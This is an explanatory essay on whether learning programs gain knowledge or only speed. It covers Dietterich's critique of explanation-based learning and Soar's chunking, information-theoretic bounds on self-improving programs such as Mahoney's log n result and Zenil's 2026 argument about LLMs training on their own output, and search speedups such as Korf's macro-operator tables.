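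Dietterich thought the comparison was misguided because the two kinds of program have different purposes. ID3 is meant to acquire knowledge it lacks, while the stacking program is meant to use its existing knowledge more efficiently. The stacking program can justify its rule only because it already has the right answer. A program learning from an outside source does not have the answer, so explanation-based learning cannot determine which inductive leap it should make.

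Mitchell and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Their method requires the learned rule to use features that are easy to evaluate. Without this requirement, they note, the program could return the definition it started with and there would be "nothing to learn". They also agree that the method only draws out what the program implicitly knows, but they call this description "somewhat misleading" because the best strategy in chess also follows from the rules, and finding it is difficult. They add that most real tasks lack a strong enough theory. No available theory of economics or the weather, for example, can prove predictions about the stock market or tomorrow's rain.

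The disagreement is mostly about which of the two achievements deserves more attention. Dietterich seems right that a proof from existing knowledge cannot replace an inductive leap, but he goes slightly too far in suggesting that a generalisation can be justified only if the program already knew it. Ellman defines a justified generalisation as one that follows from the background knowledge and the examples *together*. Suppose a program knows that colour, size and shape determine whether an object is pretty, and then learns that one small red square is pretty. It can now deduce that all small red squares are pretty, which it could not have deduced before. This generalisation is justified and new, though what is new depends on a fact from outside the program. In Dietterich's terms, this is determined knowledge-level learning.

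Dietterich also mentions a separate problem, raised by Keller: a rule with a valid proof may not make the program any faster, even if it uses only features that are easy to evaluate. LEX2's rule about constants is simple to check, but for the integral of 0x² it makes the program take a longer route to the solution.

His other conclusion was about Soar. Laird and colleagues had proposed that chunking could be the basis of a general learning mechanism, able to improve performance on every task and use any available source of knowledge, including instructions and examples. They admitted that chunking did not look capable of this at first, but argued that if Soar used such information to make decisions in its subgoals, the resulting chunks would include it. They reported early success with a simple form of user guidance.

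Dietterich replied that a learning mechanism can be general by working with a wide variety of problem solvers or by enabling every kind of learning. Chunking is general in the first sense, but by itself it guarantees only symbol-level learning. Dietterich did not claim that a system with chunking could never learn anything new. He considered chunking a good building block and cited 1987 work by Soar's developers in which it stored information from outside the system. In that case, the new knowledge came from the input, and chunking let Soar remember it.

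## How have systems that learn by chunking acquired new knowledge?

Soar's developers planned to do more with chunking than Dietterich thought possible. They first built it into Soar in early 1984. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) describes how the group came to hypothesize that chunking was sufficient for all learning. Most of their evidence was about speed. For example, one Soar program did part of the work of an expert system that configured VAX computers, and chunks from its first run shortened later runs on the same task by a factor of 20 to 200. Nobody had yet shown that chunking could store a fact Soar did not already have, and Steier and colleagues acknowledged doubts that it could.

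In *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987) tried to show that a system can acquire new knowledge with chunking as its only learning mechanism. They had Soar store facts that its existing knowledge did not imply, using two simple memory tasks. In the recognition task, Soar had to tell whether it had seen a given object before. In the recall task, it had to produce the objects it had seen without being shown them again.

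### Remembering a nonsense word

Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, explain the method using the nonsense word "gaf". For recognition, the easier task, Soar sets up a subgoal to examine "gaf" and mark it as something that has occurred. The resulting chunk has "gaf" in its conditions and the mark in its actions, so Soar marks "gaf" as familiar the next time it appears.

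To recall "gaf", Soar needs a rule with "gaf" in its actions but not in its conditions. Copying "gaf" in a subgoal and returning the copy as the result would not create such a rule. Soar has to examine the original to copy it, and a chunk's conditions include whatever the result depended on, so the new rule would produce "gaf" only when "gaf" was already present.

Soar avoids this by rebuilding the word from the 26 letters, which it can already produce. In a subgoal, it assembles letters into candidates until it gets one that it recognises but cannot yet recall. It uses the input to decide which letters to try first, which greatly reduces the search. Chunking ignores preferences that only rank options, on the grounds that they affect how quickly Soar finds a result and not whether the result is correct. The chunk therefore does not test for the input, so it can produce "gaf" when the word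 is no longer present.

The new rule lets Soar reach "gaf" without a search, and Soar uses this difference in speed as evidence that it has seen "gaf" before. When asked to recall a list, it produces the items that its rules retrieve directly and stops when they run out, on the assumption that it has seen those items and no others. This is learning at the knowledge level because, before Soar saw "gaf", more computing time would not have helped it work out that "gaf" was on the list, even though it could already assemble "gaf" and the other 17,575 three-letter strings. The learning is of the determined kind, since anyone who knew what Soar had been shown could predict what it would recall.

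If Soar sees a large ball on one occasion and a green ball on a similar occasion, it may later retrieve both features together and wrongly conclude that it saw a large green ball.

Rosenbloom and colleagues extended the method to facts such as "Fido is a dog", but this took more work. Suppose Soar has to learn that the correct response to "gaf" is "bej", a nonsense word it already knows. It looks up "bej" in memory by its first letter, so the letter b ends up in the new rule's conditions. The rule is useless for the task, because it produces the response only if someone has already supplied part of it. They solved this by having the rule produce a partial description, a word beginning with b, which Soar could then use to look up "bej".

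The 1989 chapter calls such workarounds "contortions" and concludes that significant questions remained about how well chunking could handle facts and memories of events. Rosenbloom and colleagues were still reluctant to add a separate mechanism, because they thought it could easily disrupt the existing ones. They also thought that adding one too early would have kept them from discovering what chunking implied. Chunking had turned out to imply that Soar cannot simply copy an experience into long-term memory and has to reconstruct it from things it already understands, as some psychologists believe people do.

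### Generating everything and believing nothing

Rosenbloom and Aasman developed this into a general account of how explanation-based learning can add knowledge. The domain theory in their dolphin example included statements that the program did not yet believe. At the extreme, a domain theory could generate every possible piece of knowledge, none of which the program yet believes. Examples then determine which pieces it comes to believe. On this account, explanation-based learning is symbol-level when it makes implicit knowledge explicit, and knowledge-level when it leads the program to believe statements it did not believe before.

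Soar acquires new knowledge without attaching a degree of belief to each statement. It searches in separate problem spaces, each with its own states and operators. It can generate any structure in one space without treating it as true, but in another it treats whatever it retrieves as true. Soar builds the structure in a subgoal that uses the first space. Chunking then stores the resulting rule for use in the parent goal's space, where Soar treats the structure as a fact.

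The closure argument does not apply to a theory that can generate incompatible statements. Soar can generate both "Fido is a dog" and "Fido is a cat", so it makes no sense to say that it already knew everything it could generate.

Rosenbloom and Aasman claim that such a system could in principle learn anything, given appropriate instances. This seems right, but the generator contributes only a vocabulary, just as the alphabet can spell out any fact about dogs without containing information about them. Soar learns about a particular dog, Fido, by being told about him.

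### The wheeled square, the tracked ellipse and the stationary rectangle

Soar can remember what it was told without generalising, so Rosenbloom and Aasman also had it learn a definition from several examples. It did this using a version space, the set of definitions still compatible with the examples so far. Soar has to learn which objects are "good", and the correct answer is that all mobile objects are, whatever their shape and size.

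Soar starts with hierarchies of classes, in which wheeled and tracked objects are mobile, a square is a regular polygon, an ellipse is a conic, and a rectangle is an irregular polygon. The class "any" is at the top of each hierarchy. A definition of "good" consists of one class each for mobility, shape and size.

| Example | Mobility | Shape | Size | Definitions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wheeled square: good | any, mobile, wheeled | any, polygon, regular, square | any, large | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |
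| Large tracked ellipse: good | any, mobile | any | any, large | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Large stationary rectangle: not good | mobile | any | any, large | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

After the first example, a wheeled square, Soar finds every class that the object belongs to and memorises the list, with "good" as the retrieval cue. It could have generated this list earlier, or the list for any other object, but it had no evidence for any of them.

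The tracked ellipse is also good, so the definition has to cover both objects. Soar retrieves its list and rejects the four classes that don't include the ellipse: wheeled, polygon, regular and square. Chunking then builds one rule for each rejection. Soar cannot inspect or edit its own rules, so the original rule stays unchanged. The next time Soar retrieves the definition, the original rule brings back the full list and the four new rules remove the rejected classes.

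The stationary rectangle is not good. Soar has stored all its knowledge under the cue "good", so it must first call up that cue as well to retrieve the list. The rectangle fits the remaining classes for shape and size, and it fits "any" mobility but not "mobile". A definition that allowed any mobility would include the rectangle, so Soar learns a rule that rejects "any" for mobility. If the rectangle had mismatched on more than one attribute, Soar would have ignored it because it could not have determined which mismatch mattered.

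Two definitions remain because all three examples were large. Under both, large mobile objects are good and stationary objects are not, but the definitions differ on small mobile objects.

Rosenbloom and Aasman present this as a compelling case of nondeductive knowledge-level learning. Soar has clearly learned at the knowledge level, since it could not have computed beforehand that stationary objects are not good. It is less clear that the learning is nondeductive. At each step, Soar only removes definitions that conflict with an example. If an observer attributes to Soar the belief that one of the definitions it can express is correct, then the final two definitions follow deductively from that belief and the examples. This is the exception for restricted languages that Grosof pointed out to Dietterich. But Soar would make the same assumption about any concept that someone taught it this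 way, so the observer would have to attribute a similar belief about each one. Dietterich had called this kind of attribution absurd for AQ11.

Rosenbloom and Aasman found that the domain theory, which contained the hierarchies and the rules for making inductive leaps, did the generalising, and that chunking only stored the results. Chunking generalises a rule's conditions, but Soar had to keep its definition of "good" in the actions to be able to retrieve it.

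The same restriction made it hard to combine the examples with ordinary explanations. Suppose Soar can infer that wheeled objects are fast and that fast conics are good. Chunking can turn this into a rule that wheeled conics are good. But the description "wheeled conic" is in the rule's conditions, so Soar cannot retrieve it when it works out what "good" means. Rosenbloom and Aasman had to write a second system that built explanations inside the domain theory, using rules that Soar could inspect.

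They then gave this version a small wheeled circle as a fourth example. The explanation did not depend on the circle's size, so Soar dropped "large" and arrived at the correct definition. Soar didn't need the explanation here, because a small object that is good already rules out "large". If the circle had been large, the example alone would have left both definitions in place, and Soar would have needed the explanation to determine that size did not matter.

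### Explanations put to another use

Flann and Dietterich (1989) studied another way to get new knowledge from an explanation. As Rosenbloom and Aasman summarise it, the program explains why an example falls under one concept, then uses the explanation to define a second, narrower concept.

Suppose a warehouse manager shows the stacking program object a on top of object b and tells it that this is an approved stack. The program's theory covers safety but not approval. The program proves that the stack is safe because a weighs less than b, and it adopts this reason as its definition of "approved". It will now reject b on top of a, even if a is not fragile and the stack is therefore safe. The theory did not imply that the manager cares about weight, so this is knowledge-level learning. The new definition may also be wrong, since the manager might approve of every safe stack.

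LEAP, the chip-design program, also makes an inductive leap when it treats the legal steps it has seen as good ones. According to Dietterich, it could produce every legal design before it learned anything, and afterwards it produced only those it treated as good. He concluded that the use of explanations had nothing to do with this leap.

Soar's developers had a program that solved simple algebraic equations and asked a person for advice when it couldn't decide what to do next. Steier and colleagues compare it to LEAP because it also checked the advice before learning from it. But the two programs seem to belong in different classes. If the algebra program confirmed that a step helped to solve the equation, it could also have found that step by searching for longer, so the advice only saved it time. LEAP could never have found out by searching that its users preferred some legal designs to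 others.

Rosenbloom and Aasman observe that whenever a program gains knowledge through explanation-based learning, it uses what it learned differently from the theory it learned it from. Soar treats as true a fact that it could previously only generate, or takes its ability to recall "gaf" as evidence that it has seen "gaf". The warehouse program uses a reason for safety to decide what is approved. If a program uses a derived rule only as it would have used the theory itself, the closure argument still applies.

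### What counts as the learning mechanism

Dietterich accepted that Soar had learned at the knowledge level in the 1987 experiments, but he attributed the new knowledge to the input and said that chunking stored it. For non-determined learning, he suggested that Soar might need some other simple mechanism for expressing inductive biases.

We can see how much of this disagreement is about facts by imagining the system with one part removed at a time. Without input, Soar could still assemble "gaf", but nothing would lead it to store "gaf" rather than any other string. Without chunking, it would receive "gaf" but lose it when the word left working memory. Without the hierarchies and the rules for using them, it could memorise the three objects but would have no basis for classifying a fourth. Both sides would presumably predict the same results, so this part of the disagreement is about which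 component to call the learning mechanism.

Dietterich defines a learning mechanism as a subsystem that enables any problem solver it is added to to learn. By this definition, chunking on its own only makes a problem solver faster. Soar's developers considered chunking together with the problem solving whose results it stores. Steier and colleagues conclude that Soar learns in different ways because it solves problems in different ways, using the same chunking mechanism throughout.

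If we draw the system boundary around Soar's rule memory alone, chunking produces knowledge-level learning, because what the memory puts out depends on what went in. But Dietterich points out that this is true of any simple memory unit, so moving the boundary does not settle the question either.

Researchers also disagree about whether Soar needed a second mechanism. Rosenbloom and Aasman showed that it did not need one to learn from examples, at least for simple concepts, because they could write the bias into the domain theory without changing Soar's architecture. But their result supports Dietterich's view that the bias has to come from somewhere other than chunking, because people wrote the hierarchies, just as they had supplied the 26 letters. Rosenbloom and colleagues had already listed the origin of such starting knowledge as an open problem.

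Soar's later design favours separate mechanisms for remembering facts and events. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes three long-term memories, one each for skills, facts and experiences. The memory for experiences has its own automatic learning. Chunking might have been able to do this too, but the separate mechanism suggests that rebuilding every experience through chunking was not worth the effort.

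Some researchers think work on cognitive architectures (general designs for simulating human thought) still focuses too much on speed. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) criticise much of the early work on Soar and the similar system ACT-R for "error-free speed-up learning". These systems often start with hand-written knowledge sufficient for the task, and what their developers call learning is a shortcut through it. Weitekamp and colleagues point out that nobody would say a student had learned something in class if the student could already do it without errors. Real students pick up new abilities quickly but make mistakes at first.

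One alternative to a single learning mechanism uses separate mechanisms to learn how to carry out a step, where it can apply and when to use it. Researchers tested this approach on fractions and three-digit addition and compared it with reinforcement learning and with versions that had fewer mechanisms. Each added mechanism reduced the number of examples needed by several orders of magnitude. This is some evidence against relying on a single mechanism, but the researchers did not compare the approach with chunking.

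The criticism fairly describes the emphasis of the early Soar work, but there were exceptions besides the memory and version-space experiments. Steier and colleagues describe a model, then still in development, of how children learn to predict which side of a balance beam will go down. Soar started out knowing that the weights and their distances from the centre might matter, but not how to use them. It made predictions, some of them wrong, and used the results to make better ones, so it was correcting errors and not just getting faster. But Steier and colleagues admitted that someone had to design in the possible revisions beforehand, so the complaint about hand-written knowledge still applies.

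## Can a system closed to the outside world gain knowledge?

Soar needed something from outside each time it learned at the knowledge level, such as a nonsense word or an object labelled "good". A program that receives nothing from outside may be unable to gain any knowledge. Dietterich considered twice whether such a program can gain knowledge and gave opposite answers.

Dietterich never doubted that a program that only deduces cannot gain knowledge without input. Such a program, he wrote in 1986, has "no source of novelty". Programs that make inductive leaps are harder to judge. Because a leap goes beyond the evidence, it is not obvious that it needs any evidence to start from.

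### A program that adopts its own guesses

In 1986 Dietterich concluded that such programs can learn without input. His example was an imaginary program called HL, for "hash learner". HL repeatedly generates a string of random bits and tries to read it as a sentence in logic. If the string is a well-formed sentence and doesn't contradict anything already in HL's store, HL adds it to the store. Otherwise HL discards it.

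By the 1986 definition, HL learns at the knowledge level. A new sentence never unsettles an old one, and if it doesn't already follow from the old ones, HL settles at least one more question than before. The learning is nondeductive because these additions can't be deduced from what HL held earlier.

HL would eventually outdo every other program Dietterich discussed. If it runs long enough to generate every sentence in its language, it will adopt each one that is consistent with what it already holds, and so end up with an answer to every question it can express. In the world of pretty and ugly objects, HL would classify all eight kinds of object without seeing any of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do this, and nothing in HL makes it more likely to choose the right one. If each kind is as likely to be pretty as ugly, HL will get four out of eight right on average.

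Under Newell's definition, these guesses count as knowledge, true or not, because HL would act on them. In ordinary usage, knowledge has to be true, and the person who has it needs some reason to believe it. Ordinary usage seems the better guide here, because under Newell's definition anyone could learn about soybeans by tossing coins.

But ID3 also makes predictions about the six kinds of object that its two examples leave open. These predictions are better than HL's only if ID3's preference for small decision trees suits its environment.

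Dietterich's real example was AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that receives no input and builds up a large system of mathematical concepts. It mutates and combines the concepts it has, guided by heuristics. Dietterich thought that AM plainly knew more at the end than at the start, but this is less clear than he suggests. Once a program has defined "prime number", it can state facts about primes more briefly, but the definition doesn't rule out any possible world. If the program then proves something about primes, its starting definitions already implied the result. It goes beyond what those definitions imply only if it adopts a conjecture it hasn't proved.

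### Why Dietterich changed his answer

In the later chapter, Dietterich proves that a system cannot learn at the knowledge level without input. He imagines an observer who works out how a system without input would behave given unlimited resources (its computational closure), and who does the same again later. Because the system is deterministic and has received nothing from outside, both computations give the same behaviour. At most, the system has less left to compute because it remembers some earlier results.

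HL is only an apparent counterexample, because a footnote counts any genuine source of nondeterminism as input. How HL should be classified therefore depends on where its random bits come from. If they come from a physical process such as radioactive decay, HL still learns at the knowledge level, but it receives input with every bit.

If the bits come from a formula that only imitates randomness, HL's starting state determines the whole sequence. With unlimited time before its first answer, HL would work through the sequence and adopt every sentence it will ever adopt. By the later test, HL is therefore only a symbol-level learner. The same is true of AM if its procedure is deterministic.

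In 1986 the observer considered only what followed from the sentences HL had adopted so far, whereas the later test includes everything HL would go on to adopt. Dietterich also reclassified randomness as coming from outside the system rather than inside it. He made these changes without discovering anything new about HL, which would run exactly as before. The later account is more consistent, but it oddly implies that a false guess HL will adopt next week is already part of its "knowledge" today.

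Taken literally, the later condition is also too broad, since it requires only input that changes the system's behaviour. A pocket calculator prints different answers when someone enters different sums, but it learns nothing from them. The condition only makes sense if the input has to change how the system would respond to the same question later.

### Where the system ends

Input is whatever crosses the system boundary from outside, so whether a system gains knowledge also depends on where we draw the boundary. LEX as a whole only gets faster at solving integrals, but its heuristics gain knowledge if we treat them as a separate system. Their input is the cases that LEX's problem solver has worked through, and their output is advice about which operator to use. They can give this advice only after learning, so they have learned at the knowledge level. An observer outside LEX can't see this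 change because the advice never leaves LEX. In the 1986 paper, Dietterich describes the learning as a transfer of knowledge from the problem solver to the heuristics, which leaves LEX's total knowledge unchanged.

Dietterich treated chess grandmasters the same way. It is unsatisfying to say that they gain no knowledge in years of study, even though the rules already determine the best moves. He therefore divided the grandmaster into a part that knows the rules and could in principle search every game to the end, and a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The store learns at the knowledge level, although the grandmaster as a whole does not.

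Widening the boundary has the opposite effect, but usually a small one. As long as some part of the system receives input from outside, even indirectly, and that input affects what the whole system does, the learning is still visible from outside. Only a boundary around the whole universe is certain to exclude all input, and then there is no knowledge-level learning. Dietterich adds that such a system has no visible behaviour either, so the analysis becomes pointless.

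In writing about self-improving AI, "closed" can also mean that a system runs without human help. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by how closed the loop is, from loops that include a person to fully closed ones. A program that runs experiments on real equipment by itself is closed in this sense, but every experiment gives it input from the outside world. Even a program that times two versions of its own code gets outside input, because it reads a clock to learn which version is faster on its hardware.

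### Processing adds no information

Information theory has a similar result, the data-processing inequality. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, X the data someone has collected about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X. The mutual information I(M;X) measures how many bits of uncertainty about M the data removes on average. If M can affect Y only through X, then

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;X).

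To see why, we can count the information that X and Y together carry about M in two ways:

I(M;X) + I(M;Y|X) = I(M;Y) + I(M;X|Y).

The bar means "given". Once we know X, Y adds no information about M, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

In the world of pretty and ugly objects, the true classification contains 8 bits if each of the eight kinds is independently and equally likely to be pretty or ugly. The two examples supply 2 bits. ID3's decision tree classifies all eight kinds but contains at most 2 bits of information about the true classification, and HL's guesses contain none. Unlike Dietterich's count of settled sentences, this measure distinguishes the two programs.

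The result depends on what we assume about the world beforehand. If colour alone determines which objects are pretty, only four classifications are possible, so choosing among them takes 2 bits. The same two examples are then enough for ID3 to classify everything correctly. But the information that only colour matters came from somewhere other than the examples.

The data-processing inequality concerns averages over possible worlds. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved counterparts for individual objects, known as laws of information non-growth. They use algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The information that x contains about y is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

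I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

If a program f turns x into f(x), then

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x, y or f. The term K(f) is there because a long program might have facts about y written into it.

A program that uses random bits can gain information by luck, but Levin's laws limit this too. The probability of gaining k bits about y is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. HL could gain 20 bits of information about soybean diseases this way, but the odds against it are roughly a million to one.

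Random bits easily increase complexity, though. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that a few million random changes to an organism would hardly make it more intelligent, but they would greatly increase its algorithmic complexity, because an exact description would have to list them all.

### Where Mahoney's logarithm comes from

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked the SL4 mailing list for a simulation of recursive self-improvement in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information or an outside judge. Three months later he announced a draft paper with a formal definition, and a self-improving program he called "rather trivial".

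*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Mahoney's definitions and result. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. A program has that goal if running it longer can raise the score of its output and never lowers it. Roughly, program A improves on program B if both have the same goal and A scores higher in the same time, without later falling behind for good. A self-improving program P₁ responds to a special input, −1, by printing a better program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of Pₙ grows no faster than log n.

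The logarithm comes from the number n itself. Anyone who has P₁ can produce Pₙ by running P₁ on the special input, running the result on the same input, and repeating this n − 1 times in all. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the instruction to repeat, and n. The first two stay the same length however large n becomes. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where it ends:

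K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

For the millionth version, log₂ n is about 20. Its code may be enormous, but it contains at most 20 bits more information than the first version, ignoring the smaller terms.

These bits of complexity may be worthless. In the thread that Mahoney started, someone proposed assuming that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, and McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc. A machine makes copies of itself, and each copy has a model number one higher than the last. The machines are all different, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the original or simpler, so some of the copies must be more complex. Their complexity approaches the full log n growth, but the machines don't get better at anything.

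Mahoney's bound assumes that each version depends only on the previous one, with no randomness or outside information. He intended this restriction. He did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement, though he was willing to count books on how to write books. The bound therefore does not apply to a program that reads new data between versions.

Yampolskiy takes the bound to mean that a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is true of knowledge from outside, but we can infer little from the bound about how well the later programs perform. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, replied to Mahoney that self-rewriting is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data. Mahoney agreed that, by his definitions, a self-rewriting program is no different from an ordinary one that would produce better output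 if it ran longer. This is close to Dietterich's later argument. Given unlimited time, rewriting is just a way of continuing the same computation.

### The 2026 argument against closed loops

In January 2026 a paper used these limits to argue that current AI systems cannot improve themselves indefinitely. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers large language models, which learn to predict text, and asks what happens when each version trains mostly on text from the previous one. Let P be the distribution of real data, Qₜ the distribution of the current model's output, and α the share of real data in the next training set. The next model learns to imitate

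αP + (1 − α)Qₜ.

Zenil argues that when α is zero, the model's output becomes less and less varied, because any finite sample leaves out some rare items and later versions cannot recover them. For example, suppose a program prints A with probability p and B otherwise, and its successor copies the frequencies in N samples of its output. The chance that two outputs differ is 2p(1 − p), and on average this is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples, the average chance halves in about 69 generations, and eventually the program prints only one letter.

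The decay depends heavily on the sample size. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the program loses only about 2% of its variety in total. The decay also depends on copying the samples without selecting the better ones.

Zenil also finds that when α gradually falls to zero, small errors build up and the model's average output drifts away from the real data's average. A steady supply of real data prevents this. In Zenil's equation for the average, a constant 1% share of real data keeps the expected squared error at about 50 times the error variance that a single generation adds. With a 10% share, it is about five times. The argument is therefore much weaker against a system that keeps even a modest connection to the outside world.

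Zenil also applies the data-processing inequality. If each model learns only from the one before it, training cannot increase the model's information about P. This is right if we treat P as uncertain, since otherwise there is nothing to have information about. But a checker that accepts or rejects outputs can hold information that the model lacks, and the model can learn from it. If the checker is part of the system, the system as a whole still gains no information, just as LEX as a whole gains none when its heuristics improve.

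Zenil makes an exception for systems like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, because the rules provide a perfect check. He argues that open-ended subjects such as language or physical reality have no such check. A learned checker may decay along with the model, and a model may learn to exploit a simple checker's weaknesses. These dangers are real, but a checker can be informative without being perfect. If yes and no are equally likely and the checker is wrong one time in ten, each judgement still provides about half a bit of information. Language models that train on their own checked answers provide a more direct test.

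As a way out, Zenil recommends methods that look for short programs that could have produced the data. One of them, the Coding Theorem Method, runs large numbers of small programs to estimate how likely each output is. Contrary to his claim, this method can't escape the data-processing inequality, which covers anything computed from the data, including a short program that explains it. The method may well find patterns that others miss, but if so, it does this through a useful bias or by making better use of information that was already there.

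Zenil also argues that a program that runs a Python script can produce new knowledge, whereas a language model that predicts the script's output only recombines what it has. But the script and its input already determine the output. If running the script creates knowledge, a closed system can create knowledge too, and information bounds do not rule it out. If it doesn't, Zenil's preferred methods face the same limit as language models.

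### How much the bounds limit what a program can do

The bounds allow enormous improvement. A chess program that searches every possible game to the end is only slightly longer than the rules of chess, so perfect play has low algorithmic complexity and an isolated program could achieve it. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* similarly points out that a universal program can simulate programs of any complexity, given a description of them. A machine might already be able to simulate its successor, but the successor could run much faster once someone builds it.

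Yampolskiy argues for the opposite conclusion. If a program cannot solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem. By this standard, anyone who could write a perfect chess program given a few billion years can already play perfect chess. The argument holds for computational closure, but not for what a program can do in a limited time.

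An isolated program still has limits. According to a discussion of *Contra Anton*, a program must be highly complex to eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A program whose complexity grows only with log n would need an impossibly large number of versions to become that complex. An isolated program also cannot find out which soybean diseases exist if its starting knowledge does not determine the answer.

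The bounds do not account for how soon an answer becomes available, though some newer measures of information do include computing time. By the older measures, a table of the best move in every chess position contains almost no information beyond the rules, even if computing it takes longer than the universe has existed.

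## How much can a program gain from speed alone?

A program can sort ten numbers with 45 comparisons, or by trying up to 3,628,800 arrangements until one is right. Both methods give the same answer. In 1986, Dietterich used sorting to explain how symbol-level learning makes a slow program fast, and he called his explanation "test incorporation".

The explanation starts from a naive program made of a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which accepts the correct ones. To sort the ten numbers, the generator lists all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The test checks that the first number is no larger than any of the others, and that the other nine are in order too. The test therefore contains information about the solution that the generator does not use.

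Suppose a programmer moves the first half of the test into the generator, so that the program finds the smallest number and puts it first before trying out orders for the rest. Finding the smallest of ten numbers takes nine comparisons and leaves 9! = 362,880 orders to try. Finding the smallest of the remaining nine takes eight more comparisons and leaves 40,320. If the programmer repeats this for every position, the program makes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 comparisons and has nothing left to test. The result is selection sort, a standard sorting method.

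Dietterich found the same pattern in Dendral, a program that works out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Dendral first looks for constraints in the spectrum, for example that the molecule cannot contain an NH₃ group. Its generator then never builds a molecule that violates them, although Dendral could have generated every possible molecule, simulated each one's spectrum and compared it with the real one. LEX2 also finds a constraint in advance when it works backwards from a solved integral to a condition it can check before taking the first step.

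Sometimes part of the test is missing at the start. MYCIN, for example, cannot determine which diagnoses fit a patient until a physician describes the patient, so it requests this information and narrows its candidates as the answers arrive. Dietterich used such cases to extend the theory to programs that learn deductively from outside input.

He claimed that all improvements to a generate-and-test program work by moving parts of the test into the generator. This seems too strong. If a programmer rewrites the test so that each check takes half as long, the program gets faster although nothing has moved into the generator. But this gain is tiny compared with the gain from selection sort.

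### Constant factors and growth rates

The difference becomes clearer with longer lists. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A naive program that tries a million orders per second would take about 77,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about 77 years, while selection sort needs only 190 comparisons. Adding a twenty-first number multiplies the naive program's work by 21 but adds only 20 comparisons to selection sort.

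A faster computer or a more efficient test divides the running time by a constant. Selection sort changes how the running time grows with the length of the list, so its advantage increases without limit as the list gets longer.

Many of the programs discussed so far search through sequences of steps. If there are b choices at each step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. In the time that a program needed to search to depth d, a program k times faster can search to depth

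d + log k / log b.

With ten choices per step, a thousandfold speedup lets a program search only three steps deeper. A second thousandfold speedup adds another three. With two choices per step, each speedup would add about ten.

The same speedup helps a program much more when running time grows slowly with problem size, so we can't predict the gain from the speedup alone. A thousandfold speedup lets a program solve problems a thousand times larger in the same time if running time is proportional to problem size, but only about 32 times larger if it is proportional to the square of the size.

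A better search method can reduce the exponent. If every step can be reversed, a program can search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Each search covers only half the distance, so the work is proportional to b raised to the power d/2. The program can therefore reach a depth of sixteen with about the same work that a one-way search needs to reach eight, provided that it has enough memory to store the positions it has seen.

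### A table for Rubik's Cube

Learning can remove the search altogether. Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions. Korf (1985) calculated in *Macro-Operators* that a computer trying a million twists per second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it by brute force.

The usual shortcuts did not work either. People often solve a problem by completing one part at a time, but once some pieces of the cube are in place, placing the others generally requires disturbing them. Another common method is to estimate how close each position is to the solution and move towards the closest. Korf tested four such estimates on the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube. Its 3,674,160 positions are few enough for a computer to find the true distance of every one, and they average 8.76 moves from the solution. None of the estimates picked out positions even one move closer than average, and the positions that looked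 nearest to the solution were further away than average.

Korf's program learns macro-operators (macros), which are fixed sequences of moves that the program treats as single steps. A macro may disturb pieces already in place, but by the end it has restored them and placed one more. The program stores its macros in a table with a column for each piece and a row for each position that piece could be in. To solve a scrambled puzzle, it looks up where the first piece is and carries out the macro listed there. It repeats this for each remaining piece in order, without searching.

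The Eight Puzzle shows why such a table can be small. The gap can be in any of nine squares, which leaves eight possible squares for tile 1, seven for tile 2, and so on down to three for tile 6. The last two tiles then have to be in the right places if the puzzle can be solved at all. The number of solvable positions is the product of these numbers:

9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440.

The number of entries in the table is only their sum, 42. Seven entries are for pieces already in place and need no moves, so the program has to learn 35 macros.

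| Puzzle | Positions | Macros | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 moves |
| 2 × 2 × 2 cube | 3,674,160 | 75 | 27 moves |
| Fifteen Puzzle | about 10¹³ | 119 | 139.40 moves |
| 3 × 3 × 3 cube | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 86.38 moves |

For the full cube, the learning program used less than 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX-11/780 computer and about 200,000 words of memory. It found most of the macros by starting from the solved cube and looking for two sequences of moves that take some pieces to the same places. Following one sequence and then reversing the other returns those pieces to where they started. This halves the depth of the search, as searching from both ends does. The program stored about 50,000 positions to find all macros of up to nine moves. Seven entries in the table were still empty after this search, and the program filled them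 by combining macros it had already found.

Korf also calculated that learning a table generally takes about as long as solving one scrambled puzzle by search. A program that solves many puzzles therefore quickly makes up the time it spent learning.

Using the table makes solutions longer. On the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, its solutions average 27 moves, about three times the shortest possible. In the worst case, a solution's length can be the shortest possible length multiplied by the number of pieces to place.

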